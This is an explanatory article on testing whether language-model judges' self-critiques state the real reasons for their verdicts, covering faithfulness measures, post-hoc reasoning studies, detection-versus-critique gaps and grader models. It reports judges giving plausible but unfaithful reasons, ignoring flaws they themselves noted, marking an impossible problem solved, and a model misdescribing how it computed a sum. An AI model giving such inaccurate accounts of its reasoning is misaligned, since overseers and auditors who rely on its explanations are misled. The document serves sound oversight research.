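# Testing whether a language model's critiques of its own answers reflect its actual reasons

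## What a self-critique is and what would make it faithful

A self-critique is a text in which a language model lists what is wrong with an answer that it, or a copy of it, wrote. The model can also give a verdict on the answer, such as good or flawed, a score, or a preference between two answers. A model that gives verdicts acts as a judge. A self-critique is faithful if it states what actually caused the verdict. Readers cannot assume that it does, because a model can write a sensible criticism of almost any text, even if that criticism did not affect its verdict.

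People use such critiques to check model output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid labelers at OpenAI to find faults in summaries. Those who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more faults than those working alone. Developers also train models on what judges write. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common arrangement in which the judge takes one criterion of a marking scheme at a time, writes a critique and then answers true or false. The weighted sum of those verdicts is the reward that the model is trained to increase. Auditors read critiques to find out whether an automated judge can be trusted. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, argue that a judge deserves trust only if its explanation reflects the evidence that drove its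 choice.

A labeler often doesn't need a critique to be faithful, because she can check the alleged fault against the text. Faithfulness matters more in training and auditing. If a judge marks answers down for their length but cites missing facts in its critiques, training will produce shorter answers, and anyone who reads the critiques to find out why will be misled.

### The Minecraft summary

Saunders and colleagues give an example of an answer, a verdict, a critique and a revision. The task is to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king who gives no orders and does whatever needs doing himself. At the very end, the narrator thanks "king Steve. Minecraft Steve", a character in the video game Minecraft. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, describes the king as good and active, and says the narrator is a child who has long been puzzled by how unusual the king is.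 The verdict is that the answer has flaws. The critique reads: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The revision puts the kingdom "in the video game Minecraft" and changes little else. Suppose one model wrote all four parts, which the models in that study could do because the researchers trained each of them on all the steps jointly.

| Task in Saunders and colleagues | Input | Output | In the example |
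|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Question | Answer | The medieval-kingdom summary |
| Critiqueability | Question, answer | Yes or no: does the answer contain flaws? | Yes |
| Critique | Question, answer | A criticism in ordinary language | The setting is a video game |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes |
| Conditional refinement | Question, answer, critique | A new answer that addresses the critique | Minecraft added |
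| Direct refinement | Question, answer | A better answer, written without a critique | Not shown |

Critiqueability is the verdict. A grader, which is a model that scores critiques, judges helpfulness, and a reviser does the two kinds of refinement. The verdict can also be a number. Instead of letting the model write "Yes" or "No", the researchers read the probability it assigned to each word and computed Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No)).

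The critique is right that the summary leaves out the video game, and the revision fixes this, but neither fact shows that the omission was the reason for the verdict. The judge may have reacted to the fact that two of the answer's three sentences describe the characters, when the task asked for the setting. It may also have reacted to style. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a judge could recognise from the prose which labeler wrote an answer, and guess that it is flawed because that labeler's answers tend to be, without being able to name a flaw. Or the judge may have relied on how common flaws are. Human labelers found something to criticise in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries and in a little under 70% of the best models', so "flawed" is a fair guess even without reading the summary. In any of these cases, a judge asked for a critique could still mention the video game,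 since that is the obvious thing to say about this summary.

In another sample from the same study, a summary of measures against the coronavirus in Los Angeles received a score of 0.878, a fairly confident "flawed". The model then wrote several critiques of the summary. One called the last sentence irrelevant, another called the mention of a navy hospital ship irrelevant, and a third stated that the article never claimed the ship was moving people away from outbreak areas. All the critiques were equally confident in tone, and their wording doesn't show which of these possible reasons, if any, contributed to the score.

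### Faithful, correct, plausible, useful

Three other qualities are easy to mistake for faithfulness. A critique is correct if it names a flaw the answer really has. It is plausible if readers find it convincing. It is useful if it helps someone do something, such as catch an error or write a better answer. In slightly changed versions of the Minecraft case, a critique can have some of these four qualities and lack others.

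The original critique would be correct but unfaithful if the judge had really objected to the two sentences about the characters. Adding "Minecraft" would then leave the verdict at "flawed", while cutting those sentences would change it to "good".

Suppose the judge misread the story and its critique is "The answer should mention that the king is always giving orders", when the opposite is true in the story. If adding this false claim would change the verdict to "good", the critique faithfully reports the judge's mistake. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about explanations in general, that a model can be wrong and still explain accurately how it went wrong.

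The critique "The answer should state in which century the kingdom existed" is incorrect, because the kingdom is in a video game and has no century. It is still plausible, and a reader who never reached the last line might well accept it. Readers can't tell from its wording whether it is faithful.

The critique "Read the last line of the story again" names no flaw, so it is neither correct nor faithful. It is still useful, because a reviser who follows it will see that the line mentions Minecraft.

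The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations predates self-critiques. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They argued that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility.

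A critique can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Similarly, the fact that labelers found 50% more faults with a model's help is good evidence that its critiques were useful, but doesn't show whether they were faithful.

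There is some reason to expect language models' explanations to be more plausible than faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours plausible explanations, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs people prefer, may make explanations less faithful.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen et al., 2024) compared three kinds of explanation on sentiment classification and found that the most faithful kind was different for each of three models. A result for one judge on one task may therefore be weak evidence about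 another judge or task.

### What "actual reasons" can mean

"What actually drove the verdict" has at least three workable meanings, and a critique can pass on one and fail on another.

In the most practical sense, a reason is a feature whose change would alter the verdict. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about a man named Jordan who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. Suppose the experimenter inserts one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model now answers that he wanted to take credit. Nothing else in the question changed, so the word caused the switch, and a faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention it. The influence I is 1 if the inserted word changes the model's decision and 0 otherwise.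 The mention M is 1 if the new explanation cites the word and 0 otherwise. The explanation counts as faithful when M = I, so an explanation that cites a word that made no difference also fails.

For the Minecraft summary, the experimenter would add "in the video game Minecraft" to the answer and ask for the verdict again. If the verdict changes from "flawed" to "good", the omission mattered. Two kinds of test use this meaning of faithfulness. In one, the experimenter plants an irrelevant cue and, if it changes the verdict, checks whether the critique mentions it. In the other, an observer uses the critique to predict further verdicts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is based on the principle that a faithful explanation should make such predictions more accurate.

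Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different outputs to an identical prompt, and that removing a comma can change a prediction, so a single changed verdict after an edit is weak evidence. The method can also miss real causes when they overlap. Suppose the judge would call the summary flawed either for omitting the game or for dwelling on the characters. Fixing only one fault leaves the verdict unchanged, so a test that makes one change at a time would wrongly suggest that neither affected it. A numerical score helps because it can change even when the yes-or-no verdict doesn't.

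"Actual reasons" can also mean the flaws the model can detect. If the judge reliably prefers a summary that mentions Minecraft to an otherwise identical one that doesn't, it can detect the omission, and a critique that doesn't mention the omission leaves out a flaw the model could have identified. A test of this compares how well a model distinguishes good answers from bad with how well its critiques state the difference, a gap that Saunders and colleagues set out to measure. But a model that can detect a flaw may not have based its judgment on it. A judge might pick the better summary in every side-by-side comparison and still have called the original flawed because of its style.

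In the most demanding sense, a critique is faithful only if it matches the internal states that produce the verdict. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible and arithmetically correct, but the tracing found a different process. A test that only changes inputs could easily miss the discrepancy because, for example, both methods give 94 when 59 is changed to 58.

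Tests of internal states use probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property such as "this step is wrong" from a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). A probe shows that the activations contain this information, but to show that the critique's verdict depends on it, the experimenter has to alter the activations and see whether the verdict changes.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine. It does not have to describe every internal computation, which no critique could do. But the conclusion must depend on the stated reasons, and no critical cause may be missing. Barez and colleagues also list soundness, meaning good reasoning, but do not strictly require it, since a model can reason badly and report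 that reasoning truthfully. The Minecraft critique would fall short of this standard if the omission was only half of the reason.

### Critique first or verdict first

Language models write from left to right, and everything already written becomes part of the input for what follows. A critique can therefore influence the verdict only if it comes first, and vice versa. In the protocol Zhang and colleagues call Verdict+Critique, the judge computes its verdict from the question and answer, then its critique from the question, answer and verdict. In Critique+Verdict, it computes its critique from the question and answer, then its verdict from the question, answer and critique.

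A critique written before the verdict can change it for better or worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the order of critique and verdict affects the quality of judgements, and they suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor the verdict of a weaker judge. If the model gives its verdict first, the critique can't influence that verdict, but it can either report what drove it or rationalise it.

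Cheah and colleagues make a related distinction between explanatory faithfulness, where the text reflects the decision process, and causal faithfulness, where the decision depends on the text. A critique written after the verdict can have only explanatory faithfulness. Some designs try to enforce causal faithfulness. In Tapwal and colleagues' Proof-Before-Preference procedure, the judge writes notes on each criterion with quotations from the source, cannot edit them afterward, and must score and rank from the notes alone.

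Saunders and colleagues put the verdict before the critique, but the verdict is always "Yes". The model therefore writes as if the answer has a flaw, even if the answer is perfect and regardless of the score the model would give it. A critique produced this way is not evidence that the model judged the answer flawed, so one has to look at the score to find that out.

Even if a model writes its critique before its final answer, the critique may not have influenced that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions and trained probes on their activations just before the models began writing their reasoning. On most tasks the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception was logical deduction, where the AUC was 0.69 to 0.88 and writing out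 the reasoning raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65% to 90%.

Cox and colleagues also tampered with the reasoning itself. When they replaced it with an ellipsis, at most a fifth of the answers changed in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task. When they replaced it with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. Altering the text before an answer can evidently change the answer, even when the original text did not produce it.

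Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found much the same when models decide whether to use a software tool. They also changed a model's decision by shifting its activations towards using a tool. A user had asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available was a volume control. The model originally reasoned that it could not play music, but after the shift it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. The reasoning came before the action but justified a choice that the researchers had imposed. These experiments tested answers and tool calls, not verdicts on answers, but a judge that writes its critique first may likewise have been heading for "flawed" before it wrote about the video game.

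## Comparing the flaws a model can detect with the flaws it states

To test whether a critique omits a flaw the model can detect, an experimenter first needs the model's verdict on the answer without the critique's influence. The safest way is to ask for the verdict in a separate prompt that contains the question and the answer but no critique, since a critique in the prompt can change the verdict. Saunders and colleagues could use a single prompt because the yes-or-no verdict came before the critique, and they could read its probability at that point.

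### Reading the verdict

The simplest method is to ask the model whether the answer contains flaws and record the word it writes. This loses information, because a model that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure will both usually write "Yes". The score that Saunders and colleagues used, Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No)), keeps that information. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the same formula, but calculates Pr(Yes) by adding the probabilities of all the tokens (words or word fragments) that mean yes, and does the same for no. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.25, the score is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. Some commercial services reveal only the 20 most probable tokens, so the sums can miss rare spellings.

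Many judges give ratings instead, and sampled ratings are unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 judges rate each response ten times. The most consistent judges gave their own most common rating only 70–80% of the time. Llama 70B, using a five-point scale, rated the better of two responses higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave both responses the same rating in more than 40% of pairs.

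The expected rating, which is the sum of each possible rating multiplied by its probability, avoids both problems. If a judge puts a probability of 0.5 on a rating of 7, 0.4 on 8 and 0.1 on 9, the expected rating is 7.6. If it puts 0.9 on 7 and 0.1 on 6 for another answer, the expected rating is 6.9, even though the most likely rating is 7 in both cases. Girrbach and colleagues found that "yes" probabilities cluster near 0 or 1 and track graded human ratings less well, so the expected rating is the better choice where degrees of quality matter.

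If the judge reasons in writing first, the probability of its verdict may only reflect a conclusion it has already written down. Leaving out the reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges scored by expected rating were more accurate without written reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

### The generator, discriminator and critique measures

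It is hard to put a verdict and a critique on the same scale, since one is a number and the other is a piece of text. Saunders and colleagues used each of them to choose between answers and measured how good the chosen answers were. The model writes N answers to the same question, and there are three measures:

- G, for generator, is the average quality of a single answer.
- D, for discriminator, is the average quality of the answer with the lowest critiqueability score, meaning the one the model thinks least likely to be flawed.
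- C, for critique, is the average quality of the answer with the least severe critique. The model writes a critique of each answer, and a person decides whether it is valid and how serious the flaw is. Invalid critiques count as least severe.

The discriminator-critique gap is D minus C. If it is positive, choosing answers by the model's verdicts gives better results than choosing them by its critiques, so the verdicts must depend on something missing from the critiques.

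This inference only works if the judge and the critic have the same knowledge, so the researchers trained each model on answering, judging and critiquing together. Any mistake a model could recognise in one role should then be available to it in the others. If a weaker model had written the critiques, a gap might only mean that the critic knew less.

Having the judge choose between answers to the same question also prevents it from relying on question difficulty. If the answers were to many different questions, the judge could score well by identifying which questions are hard, without finding any flaws.

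The main results use N = 2, the smallest number of answers that gives the selector a choice. A larger N is a harder test of the selector, and critiques did not do well on it. The best of four answers beat the best of two, but the best of eight may have been worse than the best of four.

The researchers measured quality by ratings from 1 to 7, by the share of answers without flaws, and by win rate, which is how often people prefer the selected answer to a single answer from the same model. The single answer is one of the N that the selector chooses from, so even a perfect selector picks that same answer with probability 1/N, which counts as half a win. It wins otherwise, so the highest possible win rate is (1 − 1/N) + 1/(2N) = 1 − 1/(2N). When N = 2, random selection gives a win rate of 0.5 and perfect selection gives 0.75.

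### An invented example

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and writes two independent answers to each. Both answers are right for 36% of questions (0.6 × 0.6) and both are wrong for 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so a selector's choice matters only for the remaining 48%, the mixed pairs with one right answer and one wrong. If the selector picks the right answer of a mixed pair with probability d, the accuracy of the selected answers is 0.36 + 0.48d. A coin flip (d = 0.5) gives 0.6, the same as G, and a perfect selector (d = 1) gives 0.84.

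Suppose the model's verdicts have d = 0.9 and its critiques have d = 0.7. Then D is 0.792, C is 0.696, and the gap is 0.096.

The value for critiques would be 0.7 if the model named the real error in 40% of wrong answers and the person checking rejected every critique of a right answer. In 40% of mixed pairs, only the wrong answer's critique would be valid, so the choice would be clear. In the other 60%, both critiques would be invalid and the choice would be a coin flip, so d = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

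The gap also depends on how often the model answers correctly. If it answered 95% of questions correctly, only 9.5% of the pairs would be mixed, and the same two values of d would give a gap of 0.019. The gap may therefore shrink as models improve only because fewer pairs are mixed. Dividing the gap by the share of mixed pairs corrects for this and gives 0.2 in both cases.

### The 2022 results and the negative gaps

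On summarisation, Saunders and colleagues found that models could detect more flaws than they stated, and that this gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. They concluded that even the larger models had relevant knowledge that they could not or did not put into their critiques. The measurement relied on human labelers, who miss flaws themselves. They found something wrong with 54% of the model's summaries when working alone and with 78% when they could see its critiques.

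The researchers also used artificial tasks in which a program could check both answers and critiques. The gap was positive on 3-SAT, where the model must make a logical formula true and the critique names a clause that fails. It was negative on six-digit addition, where the critique names a wrong digit and its correct value, and on RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions.

A negative gap more likely means that the checker helped than that the model can state flaws it can't detect. Suppose a model can't tell right sums from wrong ones at all, so that D is 0.6 in the example above. It must criticise every sum, and it correctly guesses which digit is wrong in 40% of the wrong sums. The program rejects its critiques of right sums. C is then 0.696 and the gap is −0.096, even though the program, not the model, identified the valid critiques.

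Saunders and colleagues therefore defined a corrected measure, C_m, which replaces the checker with the model's own helpfulness score. The selector picks the answer whose critique scores lower. In the addition example, a model that can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones would drop to about 0.6. They expected C_m to be lower than D on the artificial tasks but did not test this. On summarisation, C_m was about as good as C.

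The nearest thing to a clean test used pairs of summaries, one honest and one with a deliberately hidden flaw. The model wrote up to N critiques of each summary, and the highest helpfulness score among them became the summary's score. Its accuracy at picking out the misleading summary rose with N but levelled off below that of the critiqueability score. This gap is better evidence of unstated knowledge than the main result, because no person checked the critiques.

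But a critique can score high on helpfulness even when the flaw it points out is minor. For one summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, all five critiques were about the spelling of "principals". Three of them correctly said that it should be "principles", and one of these had a helpfulness score of 0.730. A selector that relies on such scores may reject a good summary with a spelling mistake and keep a misleading one. Part of the gap on summarisation may also come from using only one critique per answer. People who saw eight critiques of each answer chose better, but apparently still not as well as the discriminator.

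### What the gap implies about faithfulness

A positive gap means that the critiques leave something out, but its size does not show whether the stated flaw caused the verdict.

Suppose a judge always rejects the longer of two answers, and on this task the longer answer always contains a factual error. If its critiques correctly name the error, choosing answers by its critiques gives the same results as choosing by its verdicts, so the gap is zero. The critiques are still unfaithful, because the judge rejected the answers for their length.

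Suppose a judge rejects answers written in a careless style, and its critiques give that reason. If careless writers make more mistakes, its verdicts will select good answers. A person checking the critiques would probably mark "This reads like the work of a careless writer" invalid, so C would be low and the gap positive, even though the critiques are faithful.

### Comparisons on newer models

Studies of newer models have mostly made a simpler comparison, between how often a model calls a flawed answer flawed and how often it names the flaw. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave models worked solutions in which experts had identified the errors. The models classified each solution as correct or flawed and described any error, and another model compared the description with the expert's. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o3-mini flagged 95.8% of the flawed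 solutions but named the right error in only 61.8%.

That gap isn't a fair comparison, because o3-mini also flagged 44.5% of the correct solutions. For a judge that answers yes or no, and picks at random when it gives both solutions the same answer, d is (1 + share of flawed solutions flagged − share of correct solutions flagged) / 2. For critiques, d is (1 + share of flaws named) / 2, if the checker never accepts a critique of a correct solution. The fair comparison is therefore between the last two columns below, where the margin is the share of flawed solutions flagged minus the share of correct solutions flagged.

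| Test set in Recchia and colleagues | Model | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Margin | Flaws named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA Diamond Plus) | o3-mini | 95.8% | 44.5% | 51.3 | 61.8% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond Plus) | GPT-4o | 74.9% | 34.1% | 40.8 | 41.0% |
| Mathematics and related fields (Modified TheoremQA) | o3-mini | 98.9% | 23.2% | 75.7 | 74.7% |
| Mathematics and related fields (Modified TheoremQA) | GPT-4o | 82.2% | 28.9% | 53.3 | 52.2% |
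| Medicine (Adversarial MedQA) | o3-mini | 78.1% | 0.0% | 78.1 | 66.2% |
| Medicine (Adversarial MedQA) | GPT-4o | 47.8% | 1.6% | 46.2 | 30.2% |

The gap between detecting a flaw and describing it disappears or turns negative in science and mathematics after accounting for false alarms. The gap remains in medicine, but some of it may reflect disagreement about what the error was, since a clinician who did the same task matched the expert's description in only 34.4% of cases. The models also gave the verdict and the description in the same reply, so the verdicts were not independent of the critiques.

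False alarms matter just as much in a study of newer judges. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to find the first mistake in long records of AI agents at work. On software engineering, GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of the failed runs but identified the exact step of the first mistake in only 21.9%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. But their figures imply that GPT-5.5 also flagged about 55% of the correct runs. It therefore flagged failed runs only about 27 points more often than correct ones, which is much closer to the 21.9% it located. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged far fewer runs of either kind. Its margin was about 15 points and it located 7.2% of first mistakes, so the gap between detecting and locating is clearer for that judge. Naming a step is easier to score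 than a critique but less informative, since a judge can pick the right step for the wrong reason.

A better test includes a check for false alarms. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) wrote answers that cite an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. A judge gets credit only if it gives "replaced" as its reason. The control is the same answer with an earlier date, when the standard was still in force. In a pilot, one model objected to almost every old standard regardless of the date. A simple count of detected faults would have rewarded those objections.

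Their results also show why the verdict and the critique should be collected with the same inputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 faults when it saw only the texts of the two standards. When it also saw an incomplete record that listed the old standard as still in force, it caught one. If an experimenter collected verdicts without the record and critiques with it, the large gap between them would come from the difference in inputs, not from the model's ability to state flaws.

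### Flaws in the critique that the verdict ignores

Some newer models also state a flaw and then give a verdict that ignores it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine where the model's explanation noted that a reported value contradicted the patient's record. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a beam problem whose stated gauge reading contradicts the physics. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction but still marked the problem as solved, while GPT-6 Astra reported that it could not solve it.

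A similar pattern can produce a negative gap. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes in which only one note contained an error. The models often said that both notes contained errors. On one test set, they still cited the erroneous sentence in an average of 70% of the failures that the study categorised. A person checking those citations could have told which note contained the error, which was impossible from the verdicts alone.

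Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested whether language-model judges had recognised conflicts in the evidence that their verdicts ignored. The judges checked claims against evidence and could answer "conflicting", but often chose "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label was "conflicting". Xu then asked them, in a fresh prompt that did not mention the verdict, whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of 44 such cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45, with a quotation for each side. When a one-sided verdict had been right, they reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases, respectively. Xu excluded two other judges because, when given the fresh prompt, they too often failed to report conflicts that they had reported in their own verdicts.

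As Xu points out, asking a judge about conflict directs its attention to the conflict, so the judge may not have used this information when it gave the verdict. A second test partly addresses this problem. The judges first listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict with the list available to them. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose one side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases its own list contained evidence for the other side. The same was true in 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 cases.

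## Grading the critique with a second model

Experimenters often use a second model to grade critiques, as Recchia and colleagues did. The grader can score thousands of critiques for little money, checking whether each one is correct and whether it agrees with the verdict.

### What the grader sees

The grader's prompt contains the question, the answer (or both answers, if the verdict is a preference) and the critique. It may also contain the verdict, a correct answer, or a reference critique by a person or a stronger model. The experimenter then asks one or more of these questions:

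- Is what the critique says about the answer true?
- Does the critique make the same points as the reference critique?
- Does the critique support the verdict?

The grader gives a yes-or-no answer or a number, either for the whole critique or for each claim in it, and the experimenter averages the results. To check the grader, people grade a sample of the same critiques, and the experimenter measures how often their grades agree with the grader's.

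How often a grading model agrees with researchers' judgments of critiques depends heavily on whether it has a reference critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect. The critiques concerned examples from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human experts compare two answers and explain their preference. When asked directly whether each critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the label in 36 cases, GPT-5 mini in 24 and GPT-4o mini in 13, so the two weaker models did no better than chance. The researchers then had each model extract the main points of the critique and of the experts' explanation, which served as the reference, and counted the critique as correct if the two overlapped enough. Agreement rose to 45, 42 and 36 cases respectively, though the sample is small.

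### Splitting a critique into claims

A single grade doesn't show which of a critique's claims are right. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, therefore built MetaCritique, which grades each claim separately. GPT-4 first writes a correct answer and a reference critique. It then splits both the reference and the critique under test into the smallest statements that make sense on their own, and judges them one at a time. There are three scores:

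- Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true.
- Recall is the share of the reference critique's claims that the critique states or implies.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

Suppose a critique of the Minecraft summary makes three claims: the summary leaves out the video game, it spends two of its three sentences on the characters, and it should say that the king gives orders. The last claim is false, so precision is 2/3. Suppose the reference critique makes four claims: the summary leaves out the video game, dwells on the characters, never names Steve, and presents the kingdom as a real medieval one. The first critique covers the first two, so recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57.

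Suppose the judge called the summary flawed only because it dwells on the characters. A critique that gave only this reason would be faithful. Its precision would be 1, its recall 1/4 and its F1 0.4. The original critique, which mentions only the video game, would be unfaithful but would have the same F1. The three-claim critique would score higher than both, even though one of its claims is false.

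Sun, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's grading with the labels two postgraduate students gave the claims in 300 critiques, which a third student reviewed. GPT-4 matched their labels on 85–89% of claims, about as often as another person did. Its F1 scores had a correlation with those computed from the students' labels of 0.84 for critiques by people and 0.89 for critiques by models. When GPT-4 instead gave each critique a mark from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39.

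Splitting critiques into claims makes grading more reliable. But the students labelled claims that GPT-4 had extracted, using references that GPT-4 had written, so their agreement doesn't show that the reference critique contained everything worth saying. Recall also favours long critiques. The human critiques contained about three claims each, while the references averaged seven. The human critics had the highest precision of the five critics compared (83.2%), but their low recall gave them a lower F1 than GPT-3.5 (64.0 against 68.7). Sun, Li and colleagues warn against using recall on creative tasks, where many different criticisms are valid. The same problem arises when an answer has several flaws and the judge reacted to only one.

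### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Several groups used graders in 2026 to measure how often judges reach the right verdict but give the wrong reasons. A judge that chooses between two answers can easily do this, because guessing is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that models almost never reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning. But when choosing between two answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26.1% of the cases where its verdict was right, and one small judge did so in 44.2% of such cases.

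In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with those of the HelpSteer3 experts. GPT-5 split the experts' explanations into separate reasons and dropped the vague ones. Each judge listed five reasons, in order of importance, before giving its verdict. A grader then scored from 0 to 1 how well each of the judge's reasons matched each expert reason, and the researchers paired them so that no reason counted twice. Rationale consistency is the total score of the matched pairs divided by the number of expert reasons, averaged over all examples.

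One task asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred answer B, noting that answer A used hashtags, broke the limit and never named the product, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 gave three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini gave none and instead praised B's emoji, its clear labels and its statement that the advertisements were under 100 characters. Over the whole test, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4.

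Wang, Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", but their results don't show that o3-mini hid anything. It may have preferred B for its emoji, in which case its reasons were poor but its critique was faithful. Or it may have noticed the missing product name and written about emoji anyway. Concluding that a judge was right for the wrong reasons assumes that its stated reasons were its actual ones, which is what a test of faithfulness is supposed to find out.

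Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use a less demanding test. Their grader, Gemini 3 Pro, identifies the decisive factors in a reference critique and passes the judge's critique only if it explicitly names them. If the reference cites a calculation error and the judge's critique objects only to tone, the judge's critique fails. The researchers call the share of correct verdicts with failed critiques "spurious correctness". On HelpSteer3, it was 59.0% for RRM-32B, a model trained specifically as a judge, 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 11.7% for GPT-5 in thinking mode. It was 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that model also wrote the references and did the grading.

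The references are a weak point of this test. Two of the three datasets include which answer was better but not why, so Lai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro which answer was better and asked it to explain why. These references are themselves after-the-fact justifications of someone else's verdict. The HelpSteer3 references are better because Gemini 3 Pro compiled them from the written judgements of up to three experts.

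People also graded 53 of Qwen3-14B's critiques from HelpSteer3. Measured against their grades, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.90. That is good, but less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that passed every critique would have scored about 0.75. This assumes that about 60% of the critiques deserved to pass, as Qwen3-14B's overall rate suggests, and that F1 treats a pass as the positive result.

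The measured rates also depend on the grading method. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues found failed critiques in 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, while Wang, Wang and colleagues found them in 26.1%. These rates are more useful for comparing judges under one grader than for estimating how often a judge's reasons are wrong.

### Training judges on the grade

Two groups used the grade as a reward for training judges. In R-Align, by Lai and colleagues, the reward is 1 if the verdict is right and the critique passes, and 0 otherwise. Wang, Liu and colleagues set the reward to the critique's average precision if the verdict is right, and to 0 if it is wrong. Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose a judge lists three reasons, and the first and third match two of the experts' four. The fraction of reasons that match is 1/1 up to the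 first reason and 2/3 up to the third, so average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42.

Each group also trained judges that earned a reward for any right verdict, whatever the reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Reward for verdicts only | Reward for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 (higher is better) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing (higher is better) | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
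| Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, Qwen3-8B (lower is better) | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B (lower is better) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |

In three of the four comparisons, rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. Qwen3-14B's reasons got worse even as its verdicts improved from 74.1% to 75.5% correct. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. They suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. When the reasons were rewarded too, the share fell to 0.05%.

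Rewarding judges for their reasons also improved their verdicts. The larger judge trained by Wang, Liu and colleagues averaged 84.6% on two benchmarks for judges, against 80.3% when only its verdicts were rewarded. Both groups then used their judges to train other models, and the judges rewarded for reasons produced better ones. In R-Align, spurious correctness helped to explain differences between the trained models that the judges' accuracy did not. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B gave almost equally accurate verdicts, but a model trained with Qwen3-14B as its judge kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

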